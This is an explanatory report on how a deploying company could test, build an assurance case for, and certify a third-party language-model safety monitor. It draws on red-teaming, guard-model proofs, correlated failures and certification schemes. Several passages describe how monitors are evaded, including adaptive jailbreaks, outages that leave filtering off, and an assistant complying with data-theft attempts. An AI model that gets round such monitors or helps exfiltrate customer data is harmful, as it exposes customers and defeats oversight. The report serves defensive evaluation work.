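Airports use another method that would suit monitors. Software inserts realistic fake images of threat items among X-ray images of real bags and records whether security staff notice them. According to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, this is a regulated part of cabin baggage screening in the United Kingdom. Acme could do the same by planting attempts to steal an invented customer's record in its live traffic. Real attacks are rare and a missed one may leave no trace, so Acme might otherwise never learn how many Harbour Screen misses. Planted attempts also test the connection,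 because they will get through if someone has left the monitor in trial mode or a connector drops tool calls.

Ten planted requests a day would give Acme about 300 a month. If the monitor catches them all, Acme can claim a miss rate below about 1%, but only for attacks like the ones its staff invented. The planted requests also have to look like ordinary traffic, or Harbourgate could tune the monitor to recognise them. Because the monitor will sometimes miss one, they must lead only to fake records and a test mailbox.

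Xu's comparison of two real executions can check for leaks that look like correct answers. It requires a safe copy of the application and reveals only some kinds of failure.

### What a proof can cover

Mathematical proof seems the most attractive place to end the argument, because it can cover cases that nobody has tested. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) proves results about only the final layer of a guard model. The earlier layers turn a message into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation. The final layer multiplies each number xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total z into a score between 0 and 1 that always rises with z.

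The researchers ran 10,000 toxic messages through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting lists of numbers. (They rotated the axes first to make the box fit more tightly, which doesn't change any score.) If each number in the box lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lowest possible total is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If the score at z_min is above the threshold, the classifier will flag every point in the box, including points that no tester has tried. For example, suppose the box contains pairs of numbers, each between 1 and 3, with weights 2 and −1 and no constant. The lowest total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1, which gives a score of about 0.27. This is below a threshold of 0.5, so the classifier would not flag the point (1, 3).

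Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic messages in an ordinary test, but every box the researchers tried had a gap, including smaller boxes drawn around clusters of similar messages.

A gap might lie in a corner of the box that no real message can reach, and the researchers had no way to turn such a point back into text. However, some of the toxic messages used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. These are real failures, but they also make the proof less necessary, because any box that contains one of these messages must have a gap. Scoring the same 10,000 messages would have revealed the problem without the geometry.

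The researchers also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped clouds fitted to the same points. If the totals in a cloud have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of the cloud above a threshold τ is

1 − Φ((ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − μ) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the thresholds that best balanced the two kinds of error, this share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. BERT reached 100% at a lower threshold, but its published precision implies that it then flagged 59 of 100 harmless test messages, up from 6. The clouds are also only a rough picture of the real messages, since the Llama classifier caught 100 out of 100 in the ordinary test but got a share of 80%.

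This is not a guarantee over all text, because the proof leaves out the step that turns text into numbers, and a new harmful message could land outside the box. For Llama, a single box contained only 23% of the toxic messages held back to test it. The certificate doesn't cover harms that were absent from the sample, such as help with self-harm. A buyer also needs the classifier's weights to do the calculation, and Acme doesn't have them for a hosted product.

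### Claims, arguments and evidence

Each check covers only part of what Acme needs, so Acme has to combine several and explain how they fit together. It can do this in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the subject is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires a case that the system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". A case for Harbour Screen at a bank would therefore not cover its use in Acme's shop.

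*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes three core parts of an assurance case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is concrete facts, such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Weak cases often leave out part of the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give the example of a developer that promises to detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. The developer splits the promise into three steps and gives evidence that each is fast enough. The conclusion follows only if no time passes between the steps, so the developer has to state that as a separate claim that reviewers can question. Similarly, a laboratory result of 95% supports a claim about Acme's traffic only if the laboratory's messages resemble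 those Acme receives.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed example for safeguards of this kind. It describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer guards against this with refusal training, input and output monitors, identity checks, account bans, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and daily fixes.

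The main claim is that the assistant, with these safeguards, does not raise the risk above a threshold. Three claims support it: only one route to harm matters, the safeguards and the developer's procedures keep the risk from that route below the threshold, and the developer will keep the safeguards in place. Expert judgement of the model's abilities supports the first claim. Most of the argument is about the second.

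To support the assurance case, the developer hires a red team, a group of people paid to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and each tester tries to get them answered. The resulting curve shows how many requests a tester got answered after a given time. When a tester would have been banned, the developer tells them but lets them continue, because a real ban would interrupt the work. It then adds the time they would have needed to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

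The next step converts time into risk. Let a be the number of serious attempts a year, D the average damage if one succeeds, f(t) the distribution of time that people are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The yearly risk is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates R with the protected assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds. (The paper's formula for the case with no assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.) The red team's results enter through p(t). If a person makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. Let E(r) be the extra time needed to get past the safeguards r times. Then

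p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

In other words, the person makes the same progress but reaches each point later, and some people will have given up by then.

Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year, each attempt needs 100 requests at five a day, and anyone who finishes has a 20% chance of success. With an unprotected assistant, the work takes 20 days, and if half of the attackers persist that long, one attempt a year succeeds. If the red team needed 40 extra days to get past the safeguards, the work takes 60 days with a protected assistant, and if 10% persist, 0.2 attempts a year succeed. With no assistant, the work might take 100 days and 5% might persist, so 0.1 attempts a year would succeed. The protected assistant therefore adds 0.1 successful attempts a year. But if the red team overestimated the delay and real attackers need only 10 extra days, the work takes 30 days.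 If 40% persist that long, the protected assistant adds 0.7 successful attempts a year, seven times the original estimate.

The case therefore depends heavily on the claim that the testers are better than the attackers they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring people with a record of evading safeguards, paying them for success, and excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer. The testers' requests also have to be representative of what real attackers would ask. Red-team hours don't measure how many people will attempt an attack, how long they will persist or how much damage they would do, so experts have to estimate these.

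Testing continues after release, and the developer promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. In one simulation, a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard appears, and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a correction within a month would be fast enough. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, which seems optimistic if word of it spreads. Clymer and colleagues call their risk calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, and say this kind of case is hard to make when an attacker needs only a few requests.

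Acme has this problem. One tool call could export a customer's bank details, so fixing weaknesses within a month would be too late. Its assurance case therefore has to depend more on what happens during a single attempt.

### A case for Harbour Screen at Acme

The figures in this example are invented. Acme claims that it can expect no more than two successful thefts of customer details a year through its assistant. The claim covers English-language web chat with the current assistant and Harbour Screen 4.2 at its default threshold. It includes ordinary attempts, such as copied jailbreaks and pretexts, but not dishonest staff, stolen customer passwords or skilled attackers who keep adapting. It expires on 31 March 2027, or sooner if something important changes.

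| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour Screen receives everything the assistant reads, writes and does | Staff trace 200 test conversations and plant ten test items a day | A connector that leaves out tool calls |
| It flags most attempts | A laboratory reports 950 of 1,000 flagged | Test messages unlike those Acme receives |
| The monitor and the assistant together stop most attempts | Acme runs 1,000 attempts through a copy of the application | A new model behind the assistant |
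| The email tool sends only to the address on the order | A programmer reviews the code and automatic tests run daily | Someone widens the permission |
| Staff can cope with the false alarms | Harbour Screen flags 12 of 3,000 harmless messages | A sale that brings in different customers |
| The assistant stops using tools when the monitor is down | Staff disconnect the monitor once a month in the copy | Software that treats an error as "safe" |

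**Correlated failure.** In the copy of the application, Acme sets the monitor to record its verdicts without blocking anything. The assistant complies with 100 of the 1,000 attempts, and the monitor misses 50. Both fail on 31 attempts, compared with about five if their failures were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4. Harbour Screen therefore catches 95% of all attempts but only 69% of the attempts the assistant complies with.

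In 28 of the 31 double failures, the assistant tries to email data to an outside address, and the address rule blocks it. In the other three, the assistant discloses another customer's details in the chat. Acme can't remove the assistant's access to other customers' orders, because people expecting a gift ask about orders that someone else placed. Three out of 1,000 is 0.3%, and allowing for chance the true rate could be up to about 0.9%. Acme estimates from its logs that it faces 200 attempts a year, so it should expect 0.6 successful thefts a year, or up to 1.8, which is within the claim. But the logs contain only the attempts that someone noticed. With 400 attempts a year, the upper figure would be 3.5, and the claim would fail.

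Evidence can be correlated too. Barrett and colleagues use a formula for how much a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to a first, E₁, in support of a claim C:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

Suppose the laboratory report makes Acme 80% confident that the monitor works well enough. A second laboratory then repeats the test with the same messages. A good monitor would pass the repeated test 99% of the time and a poor one 95% of the time, so a pass raises Acme's confidence only to 81%. If a new team used its own messages instead, a good monitor might pass 95% of the time and a poor one 40% of the time, so a pass would raise Acme's confidence to about 90%.

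Acme handles a million conversations a year, so a false-positive rate of 0.4% means about 4,000 false alarms a year, or 11 a day, compared with about 190 correct alarms a year. Staff who see so few real attacks may start dismissing alarms without reading them. Acme can also use the planted items to check whether staff still respond.

A deployer has to decide whether its assistant should keep running when the monitor is down. According to a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a request still completes, unfiltered, if the filter is down or too slow. The reply carries the usual success code and contains an error message. A customer whose software doesn't check for that message would not know that the filter was off.

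If Harbour Screen is available 99.9% of the time, it is down for almost nine hours a year. Few randomly timed attacks would fall in those hours, but an attacker who noticed an outage could exploit it. Acme therefore blocks all tool calls until the monitor is running again. The assistant can still give general information about returns and delivery times, and a person handles everything else.

The laboratory's adaptive testers got past Harbour Screen on 9 of 40 goals. When Acme repeats those nine attacks on the copy of its application, one of them reveals a customer's phone number. A skilled attacker could find the same weakness and use it repeatedly. Acme limits each account to five order searches a day and suspends accounts after three alarms, which reduces the damage but doesn't rule it out. A named manager has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and the case should record the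 decision and the reasons.

The figure of two thefts a year is separate from Acme's confidence that the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine with 95% confidence, having been wrong about it one time in 20. Acme's claim needs all six sub-claims to hold. If Acme is 95% sure of each, and its doubts are independent, it can be only about 74% sure of all six. In a small part of a hypothetical cyber-safety case, Barrett and colleagues found that seven components would each need 99.3% confidence to reach 95% overall. They doubt that developers can achieve this where the evidence depends on predictions. Separate lines of support for the same sub-claim, or a more modest claim, would raise confidence.

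### When the monitor changes

Acme's evidence concerns version 4.2, which Harbourgate may replace within days. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly this can happen at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Its system watches live traffic for threats that its guard model misses. Once staff confirm a new threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, and the system checks them and trains a new version. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without handing them over to staff.

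Customers benefit a lot from this speed. In a single update, the guard model's F1 score on one new category of misinformation rose from 24.6 to 99.0 out of 100. Language models write the training data and help check the labels, so the regress of models checking models returns, but it stops because humans confirm the threat and the test sets come mostly from real traffic.

The new version can be released if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. A customer might need a stricter rule. In one experiment, Ming and colleagues trained two versions for the same threat. Their F1 scores were 98.6 and 94.0, less than five points apart, but their false-positive rates were 1.5% and 8.0%. An update that caused a similar change on an earlier threat would still pass, and a shop's staff would face five times as many false alarms.

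The rule also compares each version only with the one before, so small losses could add up, although the published scores on earlier threats show no such decline. And it doesn't protect performance on threats that Sangfor has not yet trained for. On a test set built from one published attack method, the score fell from 78.2 to 70.8 between the first and second updates. It reached 92.4 after the sixth update, which targeted that kind of attack, but a customer who relied on the earlier score would have had weaker protection in the meantime.

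Acme can't repeat a test that takes three people 80 hours every time Harbourgate changes something. It can match the retest to the change.

| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | What Acme should do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine update to the monitor | Both error rates, until Acme checks them | Run a fixed set of harmful and harmless messages |
| New base model inside the monitor | Error rates, joint failures and the adaptive result | Repeat all the tests |
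| New threshold or policy | Both error rates and joint failures | Run the fixed set and the 1,000 attempts |
| New model behind Acme's assistant | Joint failures | Repeat the 1,000 attempts |
| New tool or wider permission | The limits on what a successful attack can do | Test the permissions and repeat the adaptive test |
| New connector | Proof that the monitor receives everything | Trace conversations and repeat the outage drill |
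| New language or type of customer | Both error rates | Collect and label messages from the new traffic |
| New attack method, or a run of missed test items | The adaptive result and perhaps the detection rate | Investigate, then test against the new method |

Testing each version on the same set of messages makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose version 4.2 flags 950 of 1,000 harmful messages and version 4.3 flags 935. If each version were tested on a separate sample, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. With the same messages, Acme can count the verdicts that changed. If 20 messages are newly missed and five newly caught, a split at least that uneven would happen about 0.4% of the time if changes in either direction were equally likely. Acme should also run the old version twice to measure how often its verdicts change without an update.

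Without its own records, a buyer may not be able to tell what has changed. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a thread on Microsoft's support site, a customer reported that a filter was letting through messages it used to block. The customer had not changed any settings and asked for a log of changes. Microsoft's staff resolved the case by recommending filter settings, so the thread doesn't prove that Microsoft had updated the filter. The two examples in the thread were ordinary requests for news, so letting them through may have been an improvement.

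Acme's contract should require Harbourgate to announce updates, identify the version with each verdict and keep the previous version available while Acme runs its checks. If a result casts doubt on the assurance case, Acme can temporarily restrict the assistant, and switching off the order search might be enough. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, recommends temporary restrictions, or even a complete halt, while engineers assess the problem.

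### Does an assurance case invite confirmation bias?

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has objected for years that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 supports her objection. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss, but the actual one "missed the key dangers", as Hawkins quotes from the report. The inquiry recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed "audits of process only" and "prior assumptions of safety" among the faults of the military system.

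The usual reply is to look for reasons to doubt the case while building it. Engineers call such a reason a defeater. It can contradict a claim, cast doubt on the quality of the evidence, or cast doubt on whether the evidence, even if sound, supports the claim. For Acme, examples of the three kinds might be, in order, a theft that has already happened, a laboratory judge with a high error rate, and a test set with no messages from gift recipients. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends searching for defeaters to counter confirmation bias, and compares this to searching for hazards in a dangerous machine.

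Hawkins asks the writers of an assurance case to challenge each level of the argument before starting the next, and also calls for independent reviewers. In an insulin pump example, the engineers list three hazards: blood sugar that is too low or too high, and infection. A challenge to the list turns up a fourth, allergic reaction, and they have to extend the case to cover it. Barrett and colleagues also want people from outside the developer to attack the case, as a red team attacks the system.

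Independent review may not be enough. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list argued in 2014, in the thread *NYTimes*, that reviewers have the same bias as the writers and that fixed rules based on past accidents work better. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern, but add that nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective. Writing such rules requires a history of accidents, however, and language-model monitors have only a short one. Acme can make independent review more useful by paying the reviewer directly and rewarding serious defeaters, so that the reviewer gains from finding faults.

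Researchers have also proposed language models as reviewers. Yu and colleagues had four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, produce 960 reviews of four assurance cases. Some reviews were useful, such as one by DeepSeek-R1 that flagged a lack of evidence for the claim that a drug pump prevented overdoses. But the models also described parts of cases that didn't exist, and their scores agreed about as often as expected by chance (−0.16 to 0.15 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the results, though one person rated all the reviews and newer models may do better.

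Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini play experts from different fields and estimate probabilities for an assurance case. Using copies of one model makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate, because the copies tend to share errors.

Language models can also write the objections, or defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial cases, covering a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. People had scored the defeaters' quality by hand, and the paper proposes to automate the scoring too. Acme can use a language model to look for defeaters, because a bad one takes up only a few minutes of someone's time. But Acme shouldn't count the model's failure to find any as evidence that the case is sound, because an undeserved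 approval could leave a weakness in place for months.

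## Who could test and certify monitors, and under what rules?

Acme Retail's assurance case takes hundreds of hours, and every other shop that buys Harbour Screen would have to repeat much of it. A shared tester could do the common part once for all of them. Governments, researchers and companies have proposed or built several schemes that might help, but most assess organisations, general-purpose models or complete agents. None of the main schemes certifies that a language-model monitor meets a minimum detection rate.

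### Britain's plan for better assessors

The UK government's September 2025 roadmap is mainly about the quality of assessors. It counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which it valued at about £1.01 billion in 2024. Specialist third-party firms made up a fairly small part of the market.

The roadmap considers three ways to raise quality, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025). The first is to certify the people who do the work. The second is to certify particular processes, such as risk assessments or bias audits, though ISMS.online's *Can the UK create a multibillion pound AI assurance sector* notes that this may shut out smaller firms. The third is for UKAS to accredit assurance organisations. The law firm Wiggin (2025) notes that the government thought the market was too young for general requirements that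 whole organisations could be certified against.

The government chose to start with the people who do the testing. According to BCS, the professional body for computing, it promised a consortium that would spend its first year on a code of ethics and a skills framework. This could help Acme find a competent tester, but it wouldn't produce a test result for Harbour Screen.

The roadmap's status is also uncertain. The government's website now labels it a publication of the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026. This doesn't mean the policy has been withdrawn, but the present government may not be committed to it, so Acme can't rely on the roadmap as a working scheme.

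### Four levels of audit

A more detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), calls for independent auditors to use non-public information to verify leading AI developers' claims about safety and security. It sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much they can establish.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor examines a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides. At Harbourgate, an AAL-1 auditor might test version 4.2 thoroughly but take the company's word that customers receive the same version.

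At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the organisation. They could read Harbourgate's failed internal tests, interview the staff who approve updates and check whether the released version matches the tested one. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

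At AAL-3, the auditor would take even fewer of the company's assurances on trust, across all relevant systems and processes. For a hosted monitor, that might mean independent evidence of which model produced each verdict. AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any deception large enough to matter, such as a vendor recognising the auditor's messages and sending them to a better model. Neither level is feasible yet, and the proposal calls for research and pilot audits to change that.

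The proposal deals with updates better than an ordinary certificate does, because each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically when they no longer do. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with checks after major changes and automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly. Brundage and colleagues also want to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and they call for an oversight body that could revoke auditors' accreditation.

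The proposal covers only developers whose general-purpose models are no more than about a year behind the best, so it would exclude a small vendor like Harbourgate. The proposal's warning against judging a whole system from a test of one component is fair, but Acme has the opposite problem, since an audit of a whole developer might contain nothing about the component Acme wants to buy. Several of the proposal's many authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits.

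### AIUC-1, a standard with outside attacks

AIUC-1 is closer to what Acme needs because it requires technical tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also deals in insurance, launched it in 2025 as a standard for AI agents. It has more than 50 controls, and certified companies undergo an annual audit and quarterly technical retests. One small company runs the whole initiative commercially, as arc42's *AIUC-1* points out.

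AIUC-1's control on adversarial robustness requires qualified third parties to conduct the attack tests, according to the copy published by LatticeFlow, an AI-testing company. The summary in AIUC-1's *Security* lists quarterly tests that include jailbreaks and prompt injection. It also lists a requirement for real-time input filtering through a moderation service, with a confidence threshold for each category of risk. A company could buy a monitor to meet that requirement, but the summary gives no minimum detection rate for the filter.

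The outside tests therefore cover a bought-in monitor only as part of the agent that uses it. If testers attack Acme's assistant with Harbour Screen switched on, they learn whether the two together resist the attacks, but not necessarily how much the monitor contributed. Acme would hold the certificate, and another shop with a different assistant could learn little about Harbour Screen from it.

Testing the combination is still useful for Acme's own purposes. The standard also covers the kind of loss Acme fears most. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists safeguards against leaking personal data and exposing one customer's data to another.

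AIUC-1 changes quarterly, so a certificate's date matters. According to the guide *AIUC-1*, the update for the first quarter of 2026 modified 26 requirements, and the next one focused partly on third-party risk. A buyer should ask which edition the auditors used and whether the latest retest included the current monitor.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that performs a safety function for it, or whose failure would endanger people or property. A monitor can fit that definition, but this alone doesn't oblige anyone to test it, because the Act's demanding rules apply only to high-risk systems.

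A safety component can be high-risk if it belongs to a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside assessment under the EU product laws listed in the Act. It can also be high-risk if it protects certain infrastructure, including road traffic and supplies of water, gas and electricity. A monitor that stops an agent from sending dangerous commands to a city's water pumps could therefore qualify, but one that guards Acme's shopping assistant would not. The Act's introductory text excludes infrastructure components whose only purpose is cybersecurity, so the vendor of a monitor that only detects prompt injection could argue that its product falls outside this second category.

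Even a high-risk classification might not require testing by an independent laboratory. In the infrastructure category, the provider assesses its own system. An outside body assesses medical devices, but it examines the device as a whole and may treat the monitor as one part of the evidence.

The Act also requires the supplier of a component for a high-risk system to promise the system's provider, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. If Harbourgate sold its monitor to the maker of a medical chatbot, the maker could use this duty to ask for error rates and known weaknesses. Suppliers of free and open-source components are mostly exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

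These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, such as infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The duty on suppliers is in the same part of the Act, so a buyer that wants the information sooner has to get it by contract.

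Developers of general-purpose models have been under separate rules since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice helps developers show they comply. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. They can skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and can't find a suitable evaluator.

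The code mentions filtering a model's inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard, so an outside evaluator may well encounter a developer's own monitor. But the evaluator is assessing the developer's model, and needn't report how a separate monitor would perform in someone else's application.

### The American accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord describes four layers of control. A company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results.

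In December, the administration and the companies agreed on dates, according to Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing. The order is also awkward, because a company may hire its auditor a month before settling the standards that the auditor will check.

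Internal monitors probably fall within these audits. The controls are supposed to track a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and the internal team has to check that monitoring and detection work as intended. If OpenAI uses a monitor to catch its own models attempting cyberattacks, an auditor who ignored that monitor would leave out an important control. The audits probably also cover monitors that a signatory buys from a vendor, because the accord's published description doesn't limit controls to those a company builds.

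But that description doesn't require an auditor to test each monitor separately or publish its error rates. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies can still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Harbourgate and Acme haven't signed, so the accord doesn't cover a monitor that one sells to the other. It also doesn't cover every product a signatory sells. A guard model that OpenAI offers to customers but doesn't use as a control on its own models could easily fall outside the audit.

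Some auditors want clearer rules. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an audit firm argues that the accord doesn't specify who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits. A technology auditor makes a similar case in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). Audit firms like these would benefit from rules that exclude cheaper rivals, but so would buyers if those rivals do poor work.

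*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord leaves open the possibility of later legislation. For now, the accord creates no legal duty. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them, but it doesn't require developers to hire third parties.

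### How laboratories validate cryptography

Governments already certify at least one kind of protective software, the cryptographic module, by version. Such a module is the part of a product that encrypts data, checks signatures and protects keys. The US standards agency NIST and its Canadian partner have run a programme to validate these modules since 1995, and it now uses a standard called FIPS 140-3.

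The vendor chooses and pays a laboratory that NIST has accredited. The laboratory examines the cryptographic module's design and tests it, then sends its report to government reviewers, who question the findings and decide whether to issue a certificate. The certificate lists the module, its version and the environments in which the laboratory tested it, and normally lasts five years. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they protect sensitive information with cryptography, so vendors have a strong reason to apply.

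This arrangement deals with part of the auditor-incentive problem. A vendor can still pick its laboratory, but a lenient laboratory can't issue the certificate and risks losing its accreditation. A monitor scheme could copy the government review or go further and assign laboratories at random, as in the Gujarat experiment.

The programme is active, but vendors have at times waited more than a year for reviewers to reach their reports. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving the remaining certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list, which agencies shouldn't use for new purchases.

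Delay is a particular problem when somebody finds a flaw. The vendor can repair the module within days, but the certificate doesn't cover the repaired version. An agency may then have to choose between a validated version with a known weakness and a safer version without a certificate. NIST helps by offering a shorter route for some security fixes, but users of a monitor that changes daily would still face this choice constantly.

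The comparison fails mainly because a monitor's task may have no single correct answer. A standard encryption algorithm has one right output for a given key and block of data, and a laboratory can compare the module's output with it. For a message that asks which household chemicals people should never mix, the laboratory has to rely on people to label the right answer, and a deployer may disagree with their labels. Cryptographers also design their algorithms to stay secure when attackers know how they work, while an attacker who knows a monitor's weak spots can often exploit them.

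A certificate also covers only what lies inside the module's boundary. Heartbleed, a serious flaw discovered in OpenSSL in 2014, was outside the software's validated module, so attackers could steal data from a product even though its validated part worked correctly. Similarly, a certified monitor could work correctly but miss tool calls because a connector failed to send them.

### Accuracy standards for moderation technology

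The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 is a closer comparison because the certified technology has to recognise harmful material. The regulator, Ofcom, may order an online service to use accredited technology to find publicly shared terrorist content, or child sexual abuse material shared publicly or privately. Before issuing the order, called a technology notice, Ofcom must obtain an expert report and consider whether the order is necessary and proportionate.

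Ofcom or a body it appoints would accredit a technology against minimum standards of accuracy. A government minister has to approve and publish those standards on Ofcom's advice. Under this law, a company therefore doesn't set the accuracy standard its own product must meet, whereas under ISO/IEC 42001 a vendor sets its own targets.

An annex to Ofcom's consultation on the scheme compares ways to organise the assessment. In one, an approved third party tests, audits or certifies the technology. In a mixed approach, developers might assess their own technology while an outside body verifies the result. Ofcom's proposals centred on an audit of the developer's evidence, with independent performance tests as a possible addition.

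The consultation ran from December 2024 to March 2025. Ofcom can't order a service to use accredited technology until the minister has published the standards and some technology has met them. A buyer shouldn't treat a vendor's claim to be "Ofcom-ready" as accreditation.

Even a fully working scheme would serve a narrower purpose than Acme's. Some abuse-detection tools compare files with a database of known illegal images, which is much easier than judging an unfamiliar conversation. The law also defines which content is illegal, while each deployer of a monitor can write its own policy, so there would be less agreement about what a monitor scheme should test. A monitor scheme would have more potential testers, though, because almost anyone can assemble jailbreaks, while few laboratories may legally hold abuse images.

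### What each result would cover

The table compares the schemes by what Acme could learn about a monitor.

| Scheme | What assessors examine | Their access | Who pays | Does the result name the monitor's version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK roadmap | The skills and conduct of people who assess AI | Depends on each later assignment | Probably the assessors | No |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | A leading developer's systems and practices | Non-public information, increasing with the level | Usually the developer, though the proposal seeks alternatives | Only if the audit includes the monitor |
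| AIUC-1 | An agent and the controls around it | The working agent, documents and staff | The company that wants the certificate | Not necessarily |
| White House accord | A developer's internal controls | For the developer and auditor to agree | The developer | No requirement to do so |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system | Technical records, with help from suppliers | The system's provider | Only as part of that system |
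| Cryptographic validation | A specified module | The module and its design records | The vendor | Yes, for a module |
| UK moderation technology | Detection accuracy | Depends on the final scheme | Probably the developer | It would need to |

A certification scheme for monitors would have to combine features from several rows of the table. It could list the tested version on the certificate, as cryptographic validation does, set a minimum accuracy, as the moderation rules do, and require quarterly attack testing, as AIUC-1 does. It would also need limits on both false positives and false negatives, and tests that pair the monitor with a few common assistants to measure how often both fail together.

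### Cost, delay and help for attackers

Testing a monitor well is expensive, mostly because it takes skilled people. Running 1,000 messages through a monitor may cost less than a dollar, but three testers who each spend 80 hours on adaptive attacks, at $150 an hour, would cost $36,000. A vendor could recover that by charging each customer $36 if it had 1,000 customers, or $3,000 if it had 12.

Small vendors therefore have a fair complaint. RTAU, a UK government unit, similarly warned in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) that setting the bar for accrediting assessors too high can keep out new firms with better techniques. Desai also wants standards that smaller AI developers can afford. One answer is to require more testing where a failure could do more harm. A monitor for a recipe chatbot might need testing only on a shared set of fixed messages,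 while one that protects bank details should be tested against adaptive attacks. Large buyers could also pay into a common fund for testing, which would lower the price for small vendors and give vendors less influence over their testers.

Delay is harder to remove. If a monitor changes daily, it will have had about 14 updates by the time a two-week test ends. Making customers wait for certified updates would be dangerous when attackers have found a new jailbreak. A two-week approval process would also cancel most of the benefit of a fast system like Sangfor's.

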